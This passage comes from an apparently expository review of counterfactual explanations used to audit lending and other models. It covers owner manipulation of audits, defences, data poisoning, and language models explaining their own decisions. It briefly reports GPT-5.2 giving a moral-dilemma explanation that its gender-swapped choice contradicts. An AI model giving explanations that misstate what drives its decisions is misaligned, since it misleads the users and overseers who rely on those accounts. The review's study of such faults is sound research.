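In the first row, an auditor would have seen a gap of about 1% between the groups, while the search was missing accepted points that were, on average, about 20 times closer to the favoured communities. No other row showed a reduction of more than 4.5 times. Slack and colleagues suggest that the Wachter search was the easiest to manipulate because its objective is the simplest, and that 99 features gave the owner more ways to manipulate the model than seven did.

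Some of the German credit figures contradict each other, even in the final version. The paper lists cost reductions of 1.8 times for the Wachter search and 2.2 times for prototypes, obtained by dividing the protected group's costs before the shift by its costs after. It also lists gaps between the groups of 0.75 and 0.06 for these methods, but the groups' average costs differ by 0.57 and 3.47. If the averages for prototypes are right, that model would not have looked fair, because men's average cost was a third higher than women's. The German credit results support only a rough estimate of a twofold reduction.

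The shifts also varied in size. For the Wachter search on the crime data, the changes to all 99 features added up to 0.8 standard deviations, which is tiny. For the sparse variant on the credit data, they added up to 2.5 standard deviations across seven features, or about a third of a standard deviation each. Different advice is less surprising after a change that large.

None of the tables shows how large a change members of the protected group would need to make after the same shift. If the shift would help them as much, then the model allows easy recourse for everyone, and the lender discriminates by applying the shift to only one group. The protected group is worse off either way, but a regulator would need to know whether to correct the model or the software that produces the advice.

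A further test on about 33,000 census income records showed that the method is practical on larger datasets. With DiCE, average costs were 21.7 for the protected group and 18.3 for the favoured group, and the shift cut the favoured group's average to 8.6. Whether a model with a gap of 3.4 passes the audit depends on the auditor's τ.

### Signs that an auditor might look for

Accuracy is little help in detecting the manipulation. On the crime data, an ordinary network was right in 81.2% of cases and the four manipulated ones in 77.9% to 81.1%. On the credit data, the ordinary network scored 71.1% and the manipulated ones 69.0% to 72.0%. The credit test set has around 200 people, so a difference of two percentage points is about four people.

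Slack and colleagues also tested whether the counterfactuals were realistic. They looked for outliers by comparing each counterfactual's distance to the nearest real accepted case with that case's distance to its own nearest neighbour. The manipulated models' counterfactuals were about as realistic as an ordinary model's, and those found after the shift were more realistic. Checking that counterfactuals lie close to real data would therefore not have exposed the manipulation, and might even have rated the hidden advice higher.

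High recourse costs are not a reliable sign that a model has been manipulated. With the Wachter search on the crime data, an ordinary network gave average costs of 22.7 for the protected group and 19.1 for the other, while the manipulated network gave about 35 for each. Recourse fairness compares the groups only with each other, so the audit would have rated the manipulated network as fairer even though its costs were higher for both groups. But with prototypes on the crime data, the costs hardly changed, and on the credit data three of the four manipulated networks had lower costs than ordinary ones.

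A sharper test is to apply the shift itself. On the ordinary network, this made the advice call for slightly larger changes, up from 19.1 to 21.4. But the auditor doesn't know the shift, and with 99 features there are too many directions to try them all.

### Defences and what they cost

Slack and colleagues tried three defences, one of which was to start the search somewhere other than the person's own data. The next table shows how this affected the manipulation of the Wachter search on the crime data when the owner built a new network for each way of choosing the starting point.

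| Where the search starts | Reduction after the shift | Accuracy of the manipulated network |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own data | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| The average accepted case | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| A random point | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
| The person's data plus random noise | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

Noise almost removed the hidden advantage, probably because the noise was much larger than the owner's shift. It had a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, so over 99 features it added up to about 79 on average, while the shift added up to 0.36. Searches from the real data and from the shifted data then start from nearly the same distribution of points and tend to end in the same places.

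Adding noise to the search does not change the model's decisions, so an honest lender would lose no accuracy by using this defence, although Slack and colleagues describe lower accuracy as its drawback. The 75.3% accuracy is that of a network built to cheat despite the noise. The networks built against the sparse variant and prototypes stayed at about 80%. The real drawback is that applicants may get different advice each time they ask. This matters less in an audit, which averages over many people.

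The other starting rules are less dependable. With the sparse variant, starting from a random point made the manipulation stronger, raising the reduction from 2.3 times to 7.4 times. The case for noise is also weaker on the credit data. Based on the average costs, the reduction with noise was about 1.4 times for the Wachter search and for prototypes, but 2.6 times for the sparse variant, which is more than without noise. The paper lists 1.26 for the sparse variant with noise, which is another inconsistency.

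The second defence is to let the search change fewer features. Slack and colleagues cut the number of features it could change from 99 to 59, removing ten at random each time, and built new manipulated networks at each step. The hidden advantage shrank and the networks' accuracy hardly changed. But the model still uses the features that the search leaves out, so an applicant may not hear about the change that would be easiest for her, and an auditor may not learn that the model relies on something it should ignore, like the number of pets in the earlier example.

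The third defence, using smaller models, has the greatest drawback. Cutting the number of weights to a quarter greatly reduced the hidden advantage, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Larger networks made the manipulation about 1.5 times as effective. Slack and colleagues recommend using the most compact model that is accurate enough for the task, which is sensible where a small model does nearly as well. But eight extra errors per hundred predictions are hard to justify when the auditor could prevent the fraud by searching better.

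Search methods that guarantee finding the closest counterfactual are also needed. Exact search would remove most of the problem, because nearly identical people would be told to make changes of similar size, but it takes far more computation for a large neural network than for a linear model. Existing methods can be partially checked by comparing a person's counterfactual with real accepted cases. If one of those cases is closer to the person, the search has missed a better counterfactual.

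### What the owner has to know

The owner must know which method the auditor will use, since Slack and colleagues built each network to deceive one particular method. They argue that an owner could realistically know this because agencies often publish their tests, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard tests for toxicity. They leave open whether a model built to deceive one method would also deceive another. An auditor who uses several methods, or keeps the choice secret, may therefore be harder to deceive, but the paper doesn't measure by how much.

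The paper tested only neural networks, which are flexible enough for the owner to bend the decision boundary where they want. No one knows whether decision trees or rule lists can be manipulated in the same way. A linear model such as the two-feature example can hardly be manipulated like this, because its boundary is a straight line and searches from nearby points end near each other.

The owner must also shift the favoured group's data whenever one of its members asks for advice, so the lender's software must contain code that does this. An auditor who receives only the model will not see that code, but an auditor might discover the shift by inspecting the whole system or by comparing the advice that real applicants received with the audit results.

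A lender that may choose the audit method can often get a similar effect with much less work. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, the gap between groups in how much applicants would have to change to follow the advice depended significantly on the search method (p = 0.014). Advice to copy the nearest accepted person in the training data produced larger gaps against disadvantaged groups, while an evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidates over many rounds, produced gaps close to zero on all five datasets. The lender can therefore choose the evolutionary search and report a fair result without changing its model. That search may well be the more accurate of the two, because it isn't limited to points that match somebody in the training data. The near-zero gaps also need some caution, because the study counted a gap in the disadvantaged group's favour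 as zero.

The type of model made no significant difference, but the result for distance was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.058). With only five datasets, this is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter.

### Detecting a dishonest choice of explanations

*Fairwashing* means using explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. Hinns and colleagues studied how well an auditor can detect a simple form of it, in which the provider generates several honest counterfactuals and shows only those that suit it. In their study, the provider ran the random version of DiCE with ten seeds on census income data and secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

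When the provider claimed to pick the closest of the ten candidates, the auditor could detect the false claim by rerunning the procedure, because some of the explanations shown were not the closest. When the provider claimed to pick the candidate with the fewest changes, many candidates tied, and none of the first ten cases exposed the false claim, though eight of the first 100 did. If 8% of cases expose it, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of finding none of them, and needs to check about 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

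This auditor had the code, the seeds and the stated ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in almost any realistic setting when an auditor has only the explanations. Even an auditor with full access cannot see which ranking rules a provider tried in private and rejected.

Recent work on detection has made more progress with attributions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an earlier attack by Slack and others, in which a discriminatory model makes LIME and SHAP report that the sensitive feature is unimportant. (A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well.) A score called AXE always rated the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. This result does not carry over directly to counterfactuals, because the counterfactuals in Slack and colleagues' experiments were true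 statements about the model.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats manipulation as an open problem. It cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations computed afterwards instead of inspecting the model directly.

All of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers took the role of a dishonest model owner. No lender or agency is publicly known to have used a model built this way, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a model that successfully hid its unfairness would have passed its audits.

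### Poisoned training data

Someone who doesn't control a model can still make recourse harder by tampering with the model's training data. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, added misleading records to the training data of neural networks, random forests and linear support vector machines. They used three datasets, on diabetes, crime and credit, and four methods of computing counterfactuals. Depending on the target, recourse became harder for one person, one group or everybody.

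Data poisoning moves the decision boundary, so the person really does have to change more, and the explanation is correct. In the experiments of Slack and colleagues, by contrast, easy recourse existed but the search failed to find it. If a poisoning attack targets one group, an ordinary recourse audit will show the gap between groups, but not whether it comes from an attack, a biased dataset or a real difference between the groups. Many of the models in the poisoning experiments already had a considerable gap before the poisoning.

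Methods that look for counterfactuals close to real data were harder to affect, and attacks on them usually needed more poisoned records. One such method, FACE, builds a path to acceptance through real cases, and the attack on everyone failed against it in three of nine combinations of dataset and model. Targeting one group tended to take more poisoned records than targeting everyone, probably because the groups overlap and a change for one affects the other.

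Artelt and colleagues call the necessary amount of poisoning relatively small. The attack on everybody needed about 10% poisoning for the two most vulnerable methods and 20% to 40% for the others. An outsider would find it difficult to slip that many false records into a bank's repayment history, but the bank's own staff or a data supplier could do so more easily. Accuracy also fell as the number of poisoned records grew, which might alert a lender that tests its model on clean data. Looking for odd records is less promising, because two standard outlier detectors missed more of the poisoned records than random guessing at the true poisoning rate would have.

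## Counterfactual explanations written by language models

A separate program computed most of the explanations discussed so far by searching for an altered case that the model would accept. A language model can also write counterfactual explanations of its own predictions. For example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have changed that prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110.

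The language model does not search for a counterfactual, so its explanation is not guaranteed to be true. But anyone can check the explanation by giving the model the altered record in a new conversation, where its earlier answer cannot influence the new one.

The example comes from Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Earlier work had mostly examined whether such edits change the model's decision. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that this depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and *Mind the Gap* found that the edits did not always change the decision. Mayne and colleagues also measured whether the edits were as small as possible.

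### A test with a known nearest counterfactual

Nobody can list every possible text, so with ordinary writing nobody knows the smallest edit that would work. Mayne and colleagues therefore built three small prediction tasks and included every combination of the permitted values:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 combinations)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600)
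- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936)

They put each combination into a written template and recorded the model's decision, which gave them a complete map of its decision boundary. Then they asked the model to give a counterfactual for each case and looked it up on the map.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results over the features. Cutting a house's area from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet is a change of 500 in a range of 9,500, or 0.053. The other three features stay the same, so the distance is 0.053/4, or about 0.013. The *excess distance* is how much further away the model's counterfactual is than the nearest one on the map.

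In the open prompt, the researchers asked only for a revision that would change the model's answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained the distance formula. Each cell below gives the validity, then the average excess distance of the valid counterfactuals.

| Model | Income, open | Income, minimal | Houses, open | Houses, minimal | Heart, open | Heart, minimal |
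|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 0.15 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.32 | 15%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.19 | 32%, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 0.14 | 15%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.41 | 10%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 0.11 | 11%, 0.01 | 92%, 0.35 | 13%, 0.01 | 94%, 0.41 | 34%, 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 0.06 | 10%, 0.01 | 78%, 0.30 | 21%, 0.03 | 91%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 0.11 | 67%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.37 | 18%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.47 | 23%, 0.07 |
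| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 0.15 | 52%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.38 | 19%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.34 | 19%, 0.01 |
| o3 | 100%, 0.16 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.50 | 32%, 0.02 |

With the open prompt, nearly all the counterfactuals were valid, but many went far past the boundary. When o3 had to change a house so that it would value it above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The model would value that house above $1.5 million, but readers learn almost nothing from the example about where the boundary lies.

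With the minimal prompt, most edits stopped short of the boundary. The models found an exact nearest counterfactual in 15% of cases on average, up from 3% with the open prompt, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The small excess distances in the minimal columns make the models look better than they are, because the columns exclude failed edits and a tiny edit can succeed only if the case was already close to the boundary.

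Validity and small edits conflict here because the model has to estimate where its boundary is. A search can test candidates and stop just past the boundary, but a model relying on an estimate must either make a large edit to be safe or risk falling short. If the estimates were imprecise but equally likely to be too high or too low, edits aimed at the boundary would work about half the time. Most of the validity rates were far lower, so the models also tended to underestimate how much had to change.

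### Why the models missed their own boundaries

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes of the failed counterfactuals. The first was that the model's decision boundary might shift between runs. They reworded the income question 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary explains few of the failures.

Poor arithmetic may also have contributed to the failures of the models without step-by-step reasoning, but it probably doesn't explain o3's. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the models without step-by-step reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, while the reasoning models were right 98% to 100% of the time. o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, yet 60% of its minimal edits to houses still failed.

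The most likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own decisions. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model discussed what makes houses expensive and treated the decision as if some other system would make it. The researchers then told it to propose an edit, predict its own answer, adjust the edit and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the self-predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

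The pattern held across 20 rewordings of the request, with more random sampling, and under three other distance measures. (The paper labels the distance comparison as coming from the house-price task, but its figures match the income task.) All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Edits to ordinary text

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. They then edited the text to reverse their own answers.

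Larger models reversed their decisions more often. On film reviews, averaged over three ways of asking, the smallest Llama model reversed its decision 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across the experiments, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Most edits stayed close to the original text, although it is unknown how close the best edit would have been.

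This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may appear. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any competent reader's verdict, so a model can succeed without knowing anything particular about itself. It can also succeed without such knowledge by choosing the largest house.

One version of the request had the model first list the words behind its decision and then edit only those. The resulting edits were usually smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this version made the explanations less faithful to the model's actual behaviour, but their figures only partly support this. The edits reversed 63% of decisions on average, against 62% for the plain request and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer. For the three largest Qwen models, this version did worse than the plain request on both tasks.

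### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

A good explanation should also help people predict the model's answers to related inputs that the explanation does not mention. Researchers test this by asking a person or another model to make these predictions with and without the explanation. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports such tests with both people and models.

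*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The models explained their decisions in free text instead of proposing an edit. Five other models then predicted the original models' decisions on similar cases. In most of the datasets, these cases were real records that differed in at most two features.

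The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen 3 models did better, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

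In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue again.

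Most of the benefit remained when Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. The drop suggests that the models have some knowledge of themselves that unrelated models lack.

Newer models still make mistakes when asked directly whether an edit to a prompt would change their output. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 also mispredicted whether an edit would change how it wrote a piece of code.

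The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such errors happen. Raw accuracy can also mislead, because if edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting no change is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score models by how far they beat the best fixed guess. On questions about whether an edit would change the answer, some smaller models beat that guess by a wider margin than several of the strongest models did.

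### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Training can improve these predictions, but the gains depend on what it covers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. Some questions contained a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. On one dataset, the share of hint-driven answers that the other model could recognise from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms. With more varied alterations, prediction accuracy rose by only about two percentage points.

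Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used more varied training data. Their system finds odd behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user prompts, edits the prompts and measures what changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

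Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on planted hints and on a new source of prompts. But on the new cases they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversation and had no inside knowledge. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident counterfactuals that were often wrong. Judging a proposed edit therefore seems easier to teach than finding the right one.

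Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so the study found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. This doesn't necessarily contradict the small advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found, because they tested free-text explanations by many larger models, while Karvonen and colleagues tested two small models trained to make yes-or-no predictions.

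Training also changes the model, so the explanations it learns could describe how it behaved before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while holding its behaviour close to the original. Where the old and new behaviour still differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without this constraint, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

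### Which earlier results carry over

A gradient search can also miss the nearest counterfactual, but it tests candidates against the decision model as it runs. A language model usually gives an answer whether or not it has found a true counterfactual, and the wording gives little sign of whether the answer is correct. Submitting the altered case to the decision model tests the answer. The answer can then serve as the first guess in a search, much as in agent-based methods that query the decision model repeatedly.

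DiCE's explanations depend on the random seed, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Checking only once whether an altered case changes the decision may therefore mislead. It is safer to submit the altered case many times and report how often the decision changes, a measure similar to the invalidation rate for recourse.

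Fokkema and colleagues proved that useful advice must sometimes change abruptly between similar people. Their theorem also applies to explanations written by language models when the inputs are numbers, because it concerns the decision rule, not how someone explains it.

The finding that recourse requiring the least change is fragile does not apply to most explanations from the open prompt, because they are far past the decision boundary. They may hold up better under small errors and model updates, but they require too much of the person. Their stability needs testing, since Black and colleagues found that distance was a poor guide to stability in neural networks. Most edits from the minimal prompt fail even without errors or model updates.

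Safety margins and certificates calculated from a model's weights don't help someone who can only send it text. That person can still use sampling, by submitting slightly different versions of the altered case and counting how many the model accepts. The manipulation by Slack and colleagues does not apply directly here because it relied on a gradient search getting stuck.

Whichever method produces the explanation, a change that alters the model's prediction may not improve the outcome. The clinician can confirm that the model predicts low risk at a blood pressure of 110, but she cannot learn from this how much treating her patient's blood pressure would lower his risk.

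## What counterfactual explanations can and cannot show an auditor

An auditor who vets a lending model by its counterfactual explanations usually collects them for a sample of refused applicants. She looks for mentions of anything forbidden, such as sex or race, and compares how much different groups would have to change. If she finds nothing wrong, she approves the model. Her approval depends on five premises:

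1. Applicants will receive the same explanations that she examines.
2. The cases in her sample represent the rest.
3. The distance between the original and the altered data measures real effort.
4. The owner has not prepared the model for her test.
5. The lender uses the model that she examines.

If the auditor instead finds that the model relies on sex, only the last premise has to hold. The same explanations can therefore be strong evidence against a model and weak evidence in its favour.

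### What one verified counterfactual proves

If a model refuses an applicant but accepts an altered record that differs from hers only in sex, its decision about her depends on sex. An auditor can check this with two queries. The result holds no matter who found the altered record, how they measured distance or how many other records they passed over.

When a counterfactual changes several features, the auditor needs one more query to check whether a particular feature mattered. In the earlier example of a woman on a temporary contract, one explanation combined a raise with a change of gender to male. The raise alone might have been enough, and the auditor can check by submitting a record with the higher income and the original gender. If the model rejects that record, gender changed the decision, because the record is otherwise identical to the counterfactual.

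*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that a single honest counterfactual can show whether a linear model uses a feature. The nearest accepted point lies in the direction of the weights, so the counterfactual changes a feature exactly when its weight is not zero. In the two-feature loan example, the recommended changes of 0.8 and 0.6 equal the two weights. If the lender added a third feature with a weight of 0.1, the nearest counterfactual would change that feature by about 0.1. If the weight were zero, the feature would be absent from the explanation, which would prove that the model ignores it.

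This works only if the explanation uses straight-line distance, there are no restrictions on what can change, and the model's owner is truthful. If the lender measures distance by adding up absolute changes instead, the explanation in the loan example leaves out savings, even though the model uses them. The auditor also has to know that the model is linear, because in other models a feature that makes no difference to one applicant may decide another's case.

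Yadav and colleagues compare this method with a simpler test that works for any model and needs no explanations. The auditor submits random pairs of records that differ only in the suspect feature, and looks for a pair that gets two different decisions. If a share ε of all such pairs do, the number of pairs she needs for a probability of 1 − δ of finding one is

log δ / log(1 − ε)

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the auditor needs 299 pairs. Using a single counterfactual takes much less work when its conditions hold, but the paired test does not depend on the owner's explanations.

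Both tests miss indirect discrimination if the model never receives the applicant's race but uses her postcode. The auditor can show in the same way that the postcode affects the decision, but also needs data on the racial makeup of each postcode to judge whether it stands in for race.

### When the owner supplies the explanations

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a loan. They argue that explanations computed after the decision cannot serve the law's purposes in adversarial settings, because the bank has too many plausible explanations to choose from.

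In the German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals under a common type of complex model. The model's owner can also influence explanations by choosing which model to use. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. An owner who preferred not to give short, clear explanations could choose the forest, and an auditor could hardly object to a model that predicts about as well.

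Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanations. She has to query the model even to check that an explanation matches it, and that same access lets her test the model's decisions directly on data she chooses.

This is a strong argument against relying on the owner's explanations, but a weaker one against counterfactual search. A paired test examines only features the auditor already suspects, while a search can find one that nobody thought to test, such as the number of pets in the earlier example. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as she designs them herself.

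An auditor who runs her own search for counterfactuals still has to find out what the lender tells applicants. She can recompute explanations the lender has sent, using the same records and the lender's stated method and random seeds. A mismatch might reveal an outdated model, or software that secretly alters some people's data before the search, as in the scheme of Slack and colleagues.

To guard against such preparation, the auditor should choose her search methods only after the lender has handed over a fixed model.

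Exact search is a better defence where it is feasible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys solvers that can prove no better answer exists. Better algorithms and hardware have made leading integer-programming solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but large models remain difficult.

### How many cases the auditor needs

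A random sample of 50 applicants has about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of them. The risk is greater if the owner picks the cases, so the auditor should draw the sample herself and include enough people from small groups. Some counterfactual searches are unstable, so she also cannot assume that similar applicants would get similar advice.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who cannot make up her own test cases and sees only real people's data, with the decisions and explanations they received. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region around the person where the rule is supposed to match the model. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a rule that disagrees with the model too often within its region.

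The difficulty depends on the *locality* λ, the smallest share of the population that any of the regions contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is some model and set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time, unless the auditor sees more than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases. Here ε is the error she is willing to tolerate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The reason is that she can only check a rule by seeing several people in the same region. If a region contains one person in a million, she will need millions of records. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases that grows in proportion to 1/λ, so large regions do make auditing possible.

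Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the population lies on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. Any linear rule for a person on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, which is less than one person in a billion with 20 features.

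Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg apply their result to LIME, gradient-based methods and Anchors, which gives a range of cases in which the decision stays the same. A plain counterfactual describes one altered case rather than a region. That case usually matches no real applicant, so the campaign group could seldom check it, but an auditor who can query the model could check it with one query.

The theorem becomes relevant again if a lender states the range of people for whom its advice holds, as Günther and colleagues recommend. The claim that the model refuses everyone in that range has the same form as an Anchors explanation, but an auditor with query access can generate cases inside the range instead of waiting for them to turn up. If 299 random cases all fit the claim, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cases generated this way would contradict it, however small the range.

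### Proving that nothing an applicant can do will help

A failed search for recourse is weak evidence that none exists. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes *recourse verification*, a method that returns yes if it finds a permitted change that leads to approval, no if it proves that every permitted change leads to refusal, and otherwise abstains.

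An auditor can prove that no permitted change would reverse a decision by listing every record the person could reach and checking that the model rejects each one. An integer program builds the list by finding the smallest permitted change, adding the resulting record, excluding it from the search and repeating until no reachable records remain. The program can enforce links between features, such as making an applicant two years older when their account history grows by two years.

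They used these complete lists to check DiCE on three credit datasets. All figures in the table are percentages of the people the model refused.

| Data and model | No recourse exists | DiCE found nothing although recourse existed | DiCE recommended an impossible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 21.0% | 34.4% |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 22.3% | 21.1% | 42.1% |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.3% | 19.8% | 29.5% |
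| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 0.9% | 16.6% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 7.1% | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| German credit, random forest | 28.6% | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 4.7% | 34.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 16.5% | 5.0% | 34.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2% | 2.3% | 57.7% |

For the boosted trees on HELOC, DiCE found nothing for 42.7% of refused people, though about half of those people had recourse. Overall, 77.7% of refused people had recourse, but only 15.2% got advice from DiCE that they could follow.

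Under the HELOC logistic regression, Ustun and colleagues' integer programs missed nobody who had recourse, but they recommended impossible changes to 41.1% of refused people, including 8.1% who had no recourse. The programs could enforce limits on single features but not links between features. When Kothari and colleagues imposed only simple limits on single features, about 99% of refused people seemed to have recourse.

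Adding restrictions can only remove options, so an applicant who has no recourse under restrictions that apply to everyone has none in reality either, provided the restrictions are correct. If she seems to have recourse, her health, family or income may still put it out of reach. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag harmful models and not to certify safe ones.

The number of records can be very large. Ten independent features with five possible values each produce nearly 10 million combinations. The auditor can stop at the first record the model accepts, so she has to check every record only for people without recourse. She can also reuse the list for other models.

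A dataset of past borrowers sometimes makes the queries unnecessary. Suppose an applicant could change her own record to match those of 10% of the people who repaid their loans. If the model refuses fewer than 10% of all the people who repaid, it must accept at least one of the records she could match, so she has recourse. The dataset has to be large enough to contain many such records.

An auditor cannot list every possible change to a continuous feature such as exact income, so *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) samples from the possible changes. The formula is the same as for paired records. If 299 random changes all end in refusal, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the possible changes would lead to approval. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 random changes that all end in refusal.

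This does not prove that nothing works, because the sample could miss a small accepted region. Errors also add up across people. If an auditor tests 1,000 applicants for whom exactly 1% of changes work, she will wrongly place about 50 of them below 1%.

When people disagree about which changes are possible, Cheon and colleagues suggest repeating the test under each set of assumptions. If an applicant has almost no way to win approval under any of them, the disagreement doesn't matter. The researchers also remove restrictions one at a time to find out which one blocks her.

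None of these tests measures how hard a change would be to make, which the auditor needs to know when she compares groups. She could repeat the comparison with several plausible measures of effort and report only the gaps that appear under all of them. She could estimate effort better from records of how earlier applicants changed their circumstances, and how long it took, than from distance alone.

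### How explanations sway reviewers

Reviewers can misjudge a model even when its explanations match its decisions closely. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with US bail decisions. When asked how a model should predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, the students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

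In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three summaries of it, written as short lists of rules. Each summary agreed with the model on at least 97% of test cases. The students then said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| A summary with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
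| A summary with none of these four | 70% |
| A summary with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

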